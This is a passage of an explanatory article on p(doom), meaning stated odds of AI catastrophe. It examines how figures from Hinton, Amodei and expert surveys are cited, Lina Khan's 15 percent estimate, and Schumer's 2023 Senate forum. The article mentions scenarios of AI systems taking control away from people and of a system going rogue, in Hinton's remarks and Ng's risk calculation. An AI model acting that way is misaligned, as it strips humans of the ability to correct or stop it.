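# Politicians and regulators who state or cite odds of AI catastrophe

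## What a probability of AI catastrophe is, and whose numbers officials repeat

Since 2023 a few public officials have given their own odds that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale. Many more have repeated the odds given by AI executives and scientists. AI researchers call such a figure p(doom), from the notation p(x) for the probability of x. The term began as shorthand on internet forums around 2009. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several prominent scientists started to warn about the technology they had helped to build.

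"Doom" usually means an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control over its future. Many feared scenarios involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Some end in a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, though people could survive this.

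A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen. An aviation regulator can calculate a crash rate by dividing crashes by flights, but there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a rate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines p(doom) as a "best guess". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such estimates, himself included, is making "a wild guess".

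Breaking a guess into steps lets critics say which step looks wrong, though each step is still a guess. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20 percent. He gave AI a 50 percent chance of reaching human-level ability within a decade, and put the chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale at somewhat more than 50 percent. Those two numbers multiply to a little over 25 percent, so something else in his reasoning must have lowered the total.

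### Why two people's figures may not be comparable

Suppose one scientist says 10 percent and another says 50. They may disagree less than it seems, because they may be answering different questions.

Odds of AI catastrophe can refer to different events and time spans. According to Axios, some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Many speakers give no date, though ten percent by 2036 is far more alarming than ten percent by 2100.

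Some estimates depend on a condition. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50 percent in October 2026, assuming that someone creates superintelligence. A person who agrees with Irving about how dangerous superintelligence would be, but sees only a one-in-five chance of anyone creating it, would put the overall risk from it at 10 percent.

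Estimates also differ in whether speakers have adjusted their own judgement to allow for colleagues who disagree. In June 2024 Hinton told METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that his independent impression was above 50 percent. The figure that became famous, 10 to 20 percent, was his estimate after taking other people's views into account.

Retellings add to the confusion. *Enough predictions*, an Axios article (Scribner, 2026), described Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. Another Axios article from the same month, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, described it as the chance of human extinction. An official who wants to quote Hinton can find either version in print.

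### The Hinton and Amodei figures

The numbers that officials repeat most come from Hinton, one survey, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Elon Musk's 10 to 20 percent, which Senator Ted Cruz has repeated, is similar to Hinton's figure but is a separate estimate. Hinton and Amodei have each given their figures more than once, and their wording has changed.

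| Speaker and setting | Figure | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, BBC Radio 4, December 2024 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years |
| Hinton, CBS interview, 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control from people | none given |
| Hinton, public interview, July 2025 | 20% | catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years |
| Hinton, BBC *Newsnight*, September 2026 | 10%, "not unreasonable" | human extinction | about 10 years |
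| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | something goes "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | none given |
| Amodei, Axios summit, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. His early figure was 10 percent. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reported his Radio 4 remarks of December 2024 as an upward revision, which he explained by saying that people have never had to deal with anything smarter than themselves. He had already used the 10 to 20 percent range with METR in June, so the change must have come earlier. In the CBS interview he kept the range but applied it to a different event. Fortune quoted him on the possibility that AI systems become much smarter than people and "just take control away from us", a takeover that need not kill anyone. A few months later, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien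 beings?* (2025), he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years.

The most recent version came after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Hinton, asked about this on *Newsnight*, said 10 percent "seems a not unreasonable estimate". According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he also said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but that it would be silly to say 1 percent. He said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be 10 years away or less.

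That last remark matters more than the percentage. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35 percent a year, while over 10 years it is slightly more than 1 percent a year. Anyone who quotes "10 to 20 percent" without a date leaves out the time frame, which is the part of Hinton's view that has changed most.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". At an Axios summit in Washington on September 17, 2025, interviewer Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei answered that there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go really, really well.

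Amodei's two statements divide up the future differently, so the 25 percent he gave in 2025 may not be a move to the top of his old range. The two probabilities he gave that year add up to 100 percent and leave no room for a middling outcome, so the 25 percent may include some futures that are bad but not catastrophic. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took the phrase to cover badly misused AI and threats to societal systems as well as existential risks. Neither of Amodei's statements contains the word "extinction", so people who quote him as giving a one-in-four chance of human extinction have added it themselves.

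### What surveys of experts found

Officials who prefer not to rely on one person's opinion often cite a survey. In 2022 the research project AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers, and nearly half of those who responded gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. In speeches, officials tend to shorten this to "half of AI researchers think there is a 10 percent chance of extinction". That version omits that the result covers only the researchers who responded, that extinction was an example of an extremely bad outcome, and that more than half of the respondents gave a figure below 10 percent.

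Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked the question in several ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share who put the chance at 10 percent or more ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 percent, depending on the wording. So "more than a third" and "about half" are both fair reports of the same survey. The question closest to the 2022 one, about an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task, produced the lowest share.

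Another version asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. A minority gave very high answers, which raised the average but not the median, and a speaker can accurately cite either figure. When the question specified the next 100 years, the average fell to 14.4 percent and the median stayed at 5.

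*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted form of the 2023 question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Their average answer before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' average. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend. It also points to an added condition about AI development going "unimpeded", a multiple-choice format, and two more years of AI progress. The result is a poor guide to what experts think, but it shows how much the audience and phrasing can change the average answer.

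The largest recent expert exercise is a three-round study that two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in June 2026. As PPC Land reported, 272 researchers, policymakers and technologists from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk up to 2030, and they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10 percent or more for 18 of them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds a scenario in which governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. In that scenario, the estimated probability stayed above 5 percent for every risk and above 10 percent for five.

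The MIT percentages differ from p(doom), though they look similar. The five risks include environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, which could be catastrophic for many people without threatening the species. The percentages also cover less than four years. An official who compared them with Hinton's would be comparing answers to different questions.

### The case against the numbers, and the reply

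The best-known attack on these figures came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026. When Klein asked about Hinton's estimate, Huang replied, "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," as Scribner reported. He added that a number is not scientific just because it comes from a scientist, and he called the forecasters' track record "horrible". He also argued that talk of catastrophe does harm, for instance by frightening young people away from college. Huang has a financial interest in AI because Nvidia sells the chips it runs on, but his main point holds regardless.

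Nobody can check these numbers. Weather forecasters say "10 percent chance of rain" hundreds of times, and anyone can count whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked this way because there are no repeated cases to count. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecasts, and if it does not, that outcome is consistent with both a 10 percent forecast and a 0.01 percent one. Estimates vary widely, as one would expect without feedback to narrow them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

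Hinton concedes most of this. In a *Guardian* interview, he answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). If someone told you that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, he said, you would not get on.

People who must decide under uncertainty act on some probability, whether or not they state it. If a safety rule costs C and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by d, and the catastrophe would cost L, the rule pays for itself when d × L is larger than C. Legislators who vote it down on grounds of cost are therefore behaving as if d were smaller than C divided by L. For example, if the rule costs $10 billion and the catastrophe would destroy $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's output, rejecting the rule on cost makes sense only if it would cut the risk by less than one hundredth of a percentage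 point. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly concludes that experts' subjective estimates are useful inputs to policy even though no objective probability is available.

The reply is sound, but it supports less than the people who quote p(doom) often want. It shows that every decision assumes some probability, but it gives no reason to prefer 10 percent to 1 percent. In the example above, that choice hardly matters because both are far over the threshold. The decision depends more on d, the difference a particular rule would make, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Two senators could both put the probability at 15 percent and disagree entirely about whether licensing AI companies would lower it. The bus comparison also leaves out what people lose by not boarding. Waiting for the next bus is a minor inconvenience, whereas forgoing AI would mean giving up whatever good lies in Amodei's other 75 percent.

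### Four things an official can do with the odds

Officials who state odds of AI catastrophe, as Lina Khan did while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, are giving their own estimate and have to answer for it.

Officials cite other people's odds much more often than they state their own. Senator Bernie Sanders has repeatedly cited the 10 to 20 percent figure, which commits him to taking the estimate seriously but not to holding it himself. Citing a number also takes it out of its original context. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, 10 percent can express enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, but the public hears it as a safety engineer's verdict on an aircraft about to take off.

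In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, instead asked a room of invited experts for their odds of AI catastrophe. An official who asks for odds can get others to commit to a number without having to give one.

Rishi Sunak, as British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, both warned of extinction without giving a figure. Such warnings often come with a verbal probability, a likelihood expressed in words. A *Lancet* study of October 2026 named malicious use of AI as a possible cause of human extinction this century, with a likelihood that "remains low", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). "Low" avoids false precision, but one reader may take it to mean one in ten and another one in ten thousand.

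The speaker's office may matter because officials can write rules and open investigations, and listeners may mistake an official's private guess for a government assessment.

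## Lina Khan's 15 percent, November 2023

Lina Khan had led the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law, for more than two years when she appeared on *Hard Fork*, a New York Times technology podcast hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. The episode, *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition* (2023), came out on November 10. The interview covered the FTC's regulation of AI and whether her tactics against big technology companies were working. One of the hosts closed by asking for her probability that AI "will kill us all".

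Khan replied that she had to stay an optimist and would hedge towards lower risk. The host asked if that meant zero. "No, not zero," she said. "Maybe like 15%." A host joked about techno-optimists in government, and the conversation ended there.

Khan gave no reasons or time span, and the hosts asked for neither. The phrase "kill us all" in the question means extinction, which is narrower than the civilisational catastrophe to which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 percent that year. Taken literally, her answer suggests she was about as worried as Amodei, and possibly more so, although she called herself an optimist.

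### The risks Khan counted as her job

Earlier in the interview, Khan had said she was grateful that risks of this kind were not her job. She said the FTC was working on harms that AI was already causing or making worse: scams that use cloned voices, automated discrimination, loss of privacy, and the market power of the largest companies.

She had taken this line all year. In May 2023 she wrote an opinion article for The New York Times, which the *Hard Fork* hosts brought up with her. In the passages quoted in IAPP's *Khan*, a brief from an association of privacy professionals, she called generative AI "highly disruptive" and warned of "monopolistic control" that would keep better products off the market. Bove (2023), in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, mentioned the fear that AI might overpower its creators, then turned to the risk Khan wanted to talk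 about and Bove considered much more immediate, that the gains would go to a handful of powerful companies.

Khan had made her career with a 2017 paper on Amazon, written while she was a student at Yale Law School. In it she argued that antitrust enforcers should look at more than consumer prices. About six weeks before the podcast, the FTC and 17 states had sued Amazon.

The week before the episode came out, Khan toured Silicon Valley. In San Francisco she took questions from startup founders at the investment firm Y Combinator (Y Combinator, *FTC Chair Lina Khan on AI regulation, startup acquisitions, and more*, 2023). She said at Stanford on November 2 that the FTC saw signs of concentration in AI (Crawford, *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I*, 2023). A few companies supply the cloud computing and processors that AI startups need, and she feared they would charge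 "excessive" prices and make "coercive" demands. She also worried that AI would help fraudsters before anyone had settled who was liable. She said only that much was uncertain about the long run.

Khan gave her 15 percent estimate at the end of a week in which she had talked about AI almost constantly, nearly always as a problem of monopoly and fraud.

### What the FTC could do about a catastrophe

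The FTC's main statute prohibits unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices towards consumers. To treat a practice as unfair, the commission has to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

An AI system that might kill everyone, including its users, seems to fit the words well, except that "likely" would be hard to prove. A judge would want evidence that a particular company's product was likely to cause the harm, and an official's guess of 15 percent for the whole technology is not evidence about any one product. The company would also argue that the benefits outweigh the risk, so a court would have to weigh the future benefits and risks of AI in a consumer-protection case.

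Deception is easier to prove. If a company advertised safety tests it had never run, the FTC could bring a case without showing that the AI was dangerous. Under Khan, the agency pursued businesses that made inflated claims about AI, mostly about how much money customers could earn with it.

The FTC had no legal authority at the time to license AI models, require tests before release or order developers to stop training. Khan also could not have acted on her estimate alone, because the commission decides by majority vote whether to sue.

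The agency also relies heavily on penalties after the fact. At Stanford, Khan complained that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had limited its power to recover money for victims of fraud. If scammers keep what they take, she said, "that can create a real deterrence problem." The problem is worse with extinction, because no one would be left to sue or repay. The FTC acts in advance when it reviews mergers, but a merger case decides who owns an AI company and has little bearing on how its systems behave.

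Antitrust law could even hinder efforts to reduce the risk. Many people who fear catastrophe think competition between AI developers adds to the danger, because a company that stops to test its systems may lose its lead. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #38*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI, called for an explicit antitrust exemption for developers that agree to pause or to take safety precautions together. Khan had told her Stanford audience that there was "no exemption" from the laws on the books, though she was warning companies that use innovation as an excuse for breaking the law, not discussing safety agreements. Still, a pact among rivals to slow down is the kind of agreement that antitrust enforcers ordinarily investigate. Khan, who thought AI had a 15 percent chance of killing everyone, led an agency that might have had to challenge such a pact.

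Khan could answer that keeping the market open reduces the danger if the worst outcomes come from a few companies holding too much power over a technology that everyone depends on. She has made a version of that argument about innovation and consumer choice, though apparently not about extinction.

### A thin reaction

There is little sign that anyone in Congress or the AI industry attacked, mocked or used Khan's answer at the time. The Times did not treat it as news either. Its description of the episode mentioned AI regulation and Khan's record against big technology companies, but not the 15 percent.

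Zvi Mowshowitz responded the following week in a few lines near the end of a long issue of his newsletter, under the heading "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone". He is far more pessimistic than Khan, and in 2025 he put his own figure at 70 percent. He considered 15 percent a reasonable position so long as people recognised it as optimistic, and compared it to Russian roulette, in which one bullet in six chambers gives a 16.7 percent chance of death. He thought the number of loaded chambers should hardly affect what we do, unless it is zero or six. He offered a bargain in which everyone would act as a sane civilisation would at 15 percent and admit that the figure was optimistic.

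The Russian roulette comparison is a good answer to anyone who finds "15 percent" reassuring. But it assumes that AI, like the game, offers no benefit worth the risk. People who want to build AI quickly would dispute that assumption before they disputed the number, because they expect AI to bring cures for diseases and much greater wealth.

Khan's estimate drew little other response, partly because it came with no rule or bill for her opponents to fight. The economist Mark Duggan, introducing her at Stanford, mentioned opponents who accused the FTC of going far beyond its authority, but their dispute with her was over mergers and lawsuits. Attention also shifted a week after the episode, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. That story crowded out most other AI news for the rest of the month.

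The answer was also less startling in 2023 than it would have been a year earlier. That spring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When Khan said "not zero", she was agreeing with companies she regulated. Those companies could not easily dismiss her answer, and critics of the industry could hardly accuse her of inventing the danger.

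### How the number travelled

On December 6, 2023, Roose published an article about p(doom) in The New York Times, "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric", and included Khan's figure. That same week, Chuck Schumer asked a room of experts in the Senate a similar question. Khan's inclusion in the article is somewhat circular, since Roose was reporting a p(doom) that he and Newton had asked her for. Her willingness to answer shows that the question had spread beyond AI researchers, but not that officials were asking it of themselves.

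After that, the figure turned up mostly in lists. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, included Khan in its collection of p(doom) values as "head of FTC". Her entry has only her name and office, while some others have a note, such as Geoffrey Hinton's, which specifies the next 20 years. Another list gives her figure as about 15 percent, without a date.

Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an August 2025 article for The Atlantic, instead used the number to illustrate the mood of an earlier year. He wrote that in 2023 asking people for their p(doom) had become almost common, even outside Silicon Valley, and gave Khan's 15 percent as the example. His next paragraph begins, "Then the panic settled."

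These retellings all give the correct number but omit most of the context, including the promise to hedge low, the "maybe", the joke, and the wording of the question. They do mention her office, which gives the figure most of its weight. A reader of PauseAI's list could easily think the head of the FTC had studied the matter in her official capacity, but she said in the same interview that it was outside her job.

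### Khan on AI since the podcast

No policy followed from the 15 percent, and Khan's later work on AI continued along the same lines as at Stanford. At the agency's Tech Summit in January 2024, a colleague introducing her described a round table with artists, writers and musicians and a challenge to find defences against voice cloning, according to the FTC's (2024) transcript. That June, Fortune's *FTC Chair Lina Khan plans to go after Big Tech's 'mob boss'* (2024) reported that she meant to pursue the most powerful companies instead of "the henchmen at the bottom", and named OpenAI and Nvidia among the targets.

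In January 2025, days before leaving office, Khan spoke at the Brookings Institution in Washington. *Departing FTC chairwoman Lina Khan warns against 'AI hype'* (Combs, 2025) reports that she said there had been "a tremendous amount of AI hype" that exaggerated what some tools could do. She was talking about companies that oversold products to consumers, and her remark doesn't imply that she had lowered her 15 percent estimate. A person can think that today's tools are oversold and also fear what later ones will do.

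Her most extensive later remarks come from a conversation with the economist Paul Krugman, recorded on July 14, 2026. In the transcript, *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026), Khan describes the industry as a stack of chips, cloud computing, models and the apps that run on them, and says a company that controls one layer can use it to take over the next. She calls Nvidia a gatekeeper and mentions that the FTC had heard complaints about it. She questions whether Microsoft, Amazon and Google want AI models to become efficient, since they also sell the computing power that models use. She also discusses personal data, copyright and publishers losing readers to AI summaries. She gives no odds of catastrophe and does not mention extinction, but Krugman did not ask her about either.

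Two of her points still bear on catastrophic risk. Khan spoke warmly of open models, which anyone can download and modify, because they bring in more competitors. Mowshowitz, in the same issue that praised her answer on the podcast, argued that developers cannot take such models back after release and that users can strip out the safety measures. Khan also observed that the White House, after a hands-off start, had begun to take an interest in when and where particular models came out, which many people who fear a disaster want governments to control. She worried that the biggest companies would use their access to the president to obtain rules that favoured them.

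These positions are coherent, and concern about capture is reasonable whatever one thinks of the risk of extinction. But Khan starts from competition, and nobody could tell from these positions that she had once put the chance of AI killing everyone at 15 percent.

### A considered estimate or a polite answer

The setting suggests that Khan was giving a polite answer. Podcast hosts ask for a p(doom) at the end of an interview, half in fun, and some critics of the term think the answer mainly signals that the speaker belongs among people who have taken the risk seriously. Khan's wording was loose, and her 15 percent was in line with estimates already in circulation, including Amodei's range. It was also close to the average answers in the big 2023 survey of AI researchers, but she cannot have taken it from there because the results came out two months later.

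Her later silence supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than it may seem. Fifteen percent of the world's eight billion people is 1.2 billion, and an official who firmly expected harm on that scale would have had reason to bring it up again. But Khan had already explained that she thought of the problem as other people's work, so she could have worried about it without mentioning it again.

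Khan could, however, easily have avoided giving a substantial number. She had said she was an optimist, so she could have accepted the host's suggestion of zero or laughed off the question. Instead she rejected zero and went well above a token 1 or 2 percent. Lists of p(doom) values give 5 percent for Newton and 5 to 15 percent for Roose, so she was not matching a more frightened host. She had also said that she would lean towards the low side. If she meant that literally, her private figure was higher than 15 percent, but people seldom mean such remarks so precisely in conversation.

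Khan most likely thought the danger was real but had never tried to measure it. She was answering a question about extinction off the cuff, and listeners would have learned much the same about her views if she had said 10 or 20 percent. Writers can fairly report that a sitting FTC chair declined to call the risk zero, but it would be wrong to cite the 15 percent as the finding of a regulator who had looked into it.

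## Chuck Schumer asks a Senate forum for its odds, December 2023

Less than a month after Lina Khan gave her 15 percent estimate on a podcast, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, asked invited experts much the same question. In June 2023 he had argued that ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with AI and promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" instead. He hosted them with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

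The senators held nine forums with 165 guests between September and December, according to Lazzaro (2023) in *2023's most pleasant surprise*. They moderated while the guests argued in front of congressional staff and any other senators who dropped in. They drew a lot of criticism for keeping out the press and the public, and for a first guest list that featured Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, though union and civil-rights leaders attended too. Mike Capps, who runs an AI company and spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the closed doors helped because nobody was trying to get a partisan zinger on television.

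The eighth forum, on the morning of December 6, dealt with "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The seventeen guests included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng, and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Malo Bourgon came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction. The guests also included the sceptics Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

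### Thirty seconds each

Schumer opened by asking all seventeen for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. According to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, each had thirty seconds or less to answer. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, which relied on unnamed people in the room, includes only the p(doom) question. The p(hope) question therefore rests on Miller's account, which is probably right because she interviewed several named participants.

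Neither account explains what Schumer meant by p(hope). If he meant the chance that AGI turns out very well, the two answers could add up to less than 100 percent, with the remainder being the chance of something in between. That would have been a better question than p(doom) alone, though a lot to answer in half a minute.

One participant told Axios that the exercise was "kind of surreal" and that people gave widely varying answers or declined to give one. Bourgon was encouraged that senators took the subject seriously enough to ask. He put his own figure somewhere in the double digits and told Miller he saw little use in being more precise. He would find the risk unacceptable whether the odds were those of a coin flip, two heads in a row or Russian roulette.

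Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that the threat is "not a probability, it's a decision problem," because people are deciding what will happen, not forecasting the weather. Omaar gave no number either, but said her range for AGI was about the same as for other hypothetical, unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

Some participants said zero. Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI, and that he found it disappointing "how much people's interests dictate their beliefs". This is one participant's recollection, and neither Miller nor Axios names anyone who said zero. Financial interest also can't fully explain the answers. Dario Amodei had given 10 to 25 percent that same year, so Anthropic's representative would have contradicted his boss by saying zero. Ng argued in writing that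 there are also incentives to overstate the risk, because large companies gain from rules that keep out smaller competitors and nonprofits raise money on fear.

### What the participants put in writing

Participants also submitted statements of up to five pages before the event, and the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen. The most worried guests used strong language but gave no numerical odds. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, called human extinction "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, described catastrophic outcomes as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", although his own estimate that year was about 20 percent. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, wrote of "an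 unacceptable risk".

Two sceptics also gave no numbers. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) listed "AI doomerism" among the greatest risks of the period and complained that people who predict the end of humanity offer little or no data. Omaar (2023) compared the fear of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would swallow the Earth. She still thought that policymakers should prepare, because they cannot know which experts are right. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would watch for signs of AGI and raise the alarm.

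In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023), the guest least worried about the danger, estimated the odds of a scenario in which AI takes over and wipes out humanity within 100 years. He gave less than 1 in 1,000 to a top AI system going rogue with a goal that involves killing everyone, less than 1 in 100 to other AI systems failing to catch it, and less than 1 in 100 to the rogue system obtaining the means to do it. Multiplied together, these give less than 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but said he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

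The second of Ng's three numbers looks the weakest. If a company's best system went rogue because nobody knew how to align it, rival systems built in much the same way might have the same fault and would then offer little protection. Someone who put the three steps at 10, 50 and 20 percent would get 1 percent, 100,000 times Ng's result. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction, so the total risk has to be larger. Still, a senator could have learned more by asking Bengio which of Ng's three steps he disputed than from hearing "20 percent".

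Schumer's published remarks contain no odds and don't mention that he asked the forum for its p(doom). In his prepared *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he promised to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" without causing panic. He asked the guests to avoid the usual comparisons, since AI was neither as innocuous as electricity nor, in most uses, as dangerous as nuclear power. In his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he said that alignment research was "key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government should help make sure it happened quickly.

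### Calmer than Schumer expected

Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up but would not give his own p(doom). He said some participants were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reports that he told reporters much the same, and that other attendees described a clear divide over how serious the danger was.

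Schumer's impression depended on whom he invited and what he expected of them. Some guests put the odds at zero and others refused to answer, so the discussion may well have sounded calm. But Bourgon had just told the senators in writing that extinction was the most likely result of the course AI companies were on, and he gave a double-digit figure when asked. Bengio's statement was not reassuring either.

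Young, one of the Republican hosts, told the Examiner that it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", but that there are "many gradations in between". He wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. This is a fair objection to p(doom), which gives one probability for one outcome and leaves out, for example, an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. But Young's approach would need a separate probability for each level of harm.

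### The roadmap of May 2024

On May 15, 2024, the four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap based on the forums. Its introduction mentions "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios", but the chapter "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", which shares its title with the eighth forum, contains neither the word "existential" nor the word "alignment". Five months earlier, Schumer had called alignment research the key to reducing existential risk.

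The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They asked the Senate's committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, covering short-, medium- and long-term risks, and to work out when the government should require tests before release. They also supported funding for the new US AI Safety Institute and proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence.

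The roadmap gives no probability of catastrophe. It comes closest in the national security chapter, where the senators asked committees to define AGI and then to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks" it would pose. Schumer had asked seventeen people for roughly the same assessment, in thirty seconds each. The roadmap's request is better because it separates the chance that someone builds AGI from the harm AGI would do, and it calls for policy to follow from the analysis. But it set no deadline and did not name the committees.

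The senators mostly recommended further study of long-term risk. Their harshest critics were not necessarily people who feared extinction. The director of a digital rights group, quoted in Fight for the Future's *Schumer's new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* (2024), called the senators' framework "pathetic" on discrimination and civil rights. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a law requiring developers to test their models before release.

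### The lobbying campaign

Between the forum and the roadmap, debate in Washington shifted away from catastrophe. IBM and Meta led a loose lobbying campaign that also included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Casado had made the same argument about China in his statement to the forum.

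Some members of the House of Representatives changed how they talked about AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said in 2023 that the most advanced AI "freaked" him out, and had called for regulation. By spring 2024 he was co-chairing the House task force on AI, and he told Politico that before legislating he would have to know which danger a law was meant to prevent. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, said his colleagues had become "much more realistic" and no longer imagined an army of evil robots.

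It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the lobbyists. Another year had passed without a disaster, and Lieu had taken on a job that required him to write policy with Republicans. People who feared catastrophe also had money and lobbyists. Lieu's demand was also reasonable, and a p(doom) could not have met it, because a legislator can learn from a figure of 20 percent how worried someone is, but not what to prohibit.

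### Polling a panel as a way to learn

Schumer's exercise was a poor survey. Nobody seems to have told the participants what counted as doom or by what date. They answered in front of rivals, colleagues and senators, so some may have adjusted their figures toward those they had just heard. The hosts had chosen guests to represent different interests, which is sensible for a debate but makes the average meaningless. Averaging Bengio's 20 percent with Ng's 1 in 10 million gives about 10 percent, which neither would accept.

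Schumer's question was a way to start a discussion, not a survey. Seventeen thirty-second answers would take less than nine minutes, and an hour's discussion of the risks followed. The question made it hard for guests to say only that they take safety seriously, and it immediately showed the senators that eminent experts were far apart. Meeting behind closed doors may have made the answers franker, but it also means that nobody outside can now check who said what.

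The guests were already writing statements, so Schumer could easily have learned more by asking each of them in advance for a probability, with a defined event, a date and the reasoning behind it. Russell's objection suggests that, if the outcome depends on what governments do, a legislator should ask for two probabilities, one assuming that Congress does nothing and one assuming that it passes a particular law. The difference between them would be the guest's estimate of how much the law would change the risk.

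### An experiment with numbers and national security officials

Critics of numerical odds often worry that a number makes a guess look scientific and so pushes officials into rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on 407 officials, most of them officers, enrolled at two US military colleges, and on about 3,000 members of the public recruited online.

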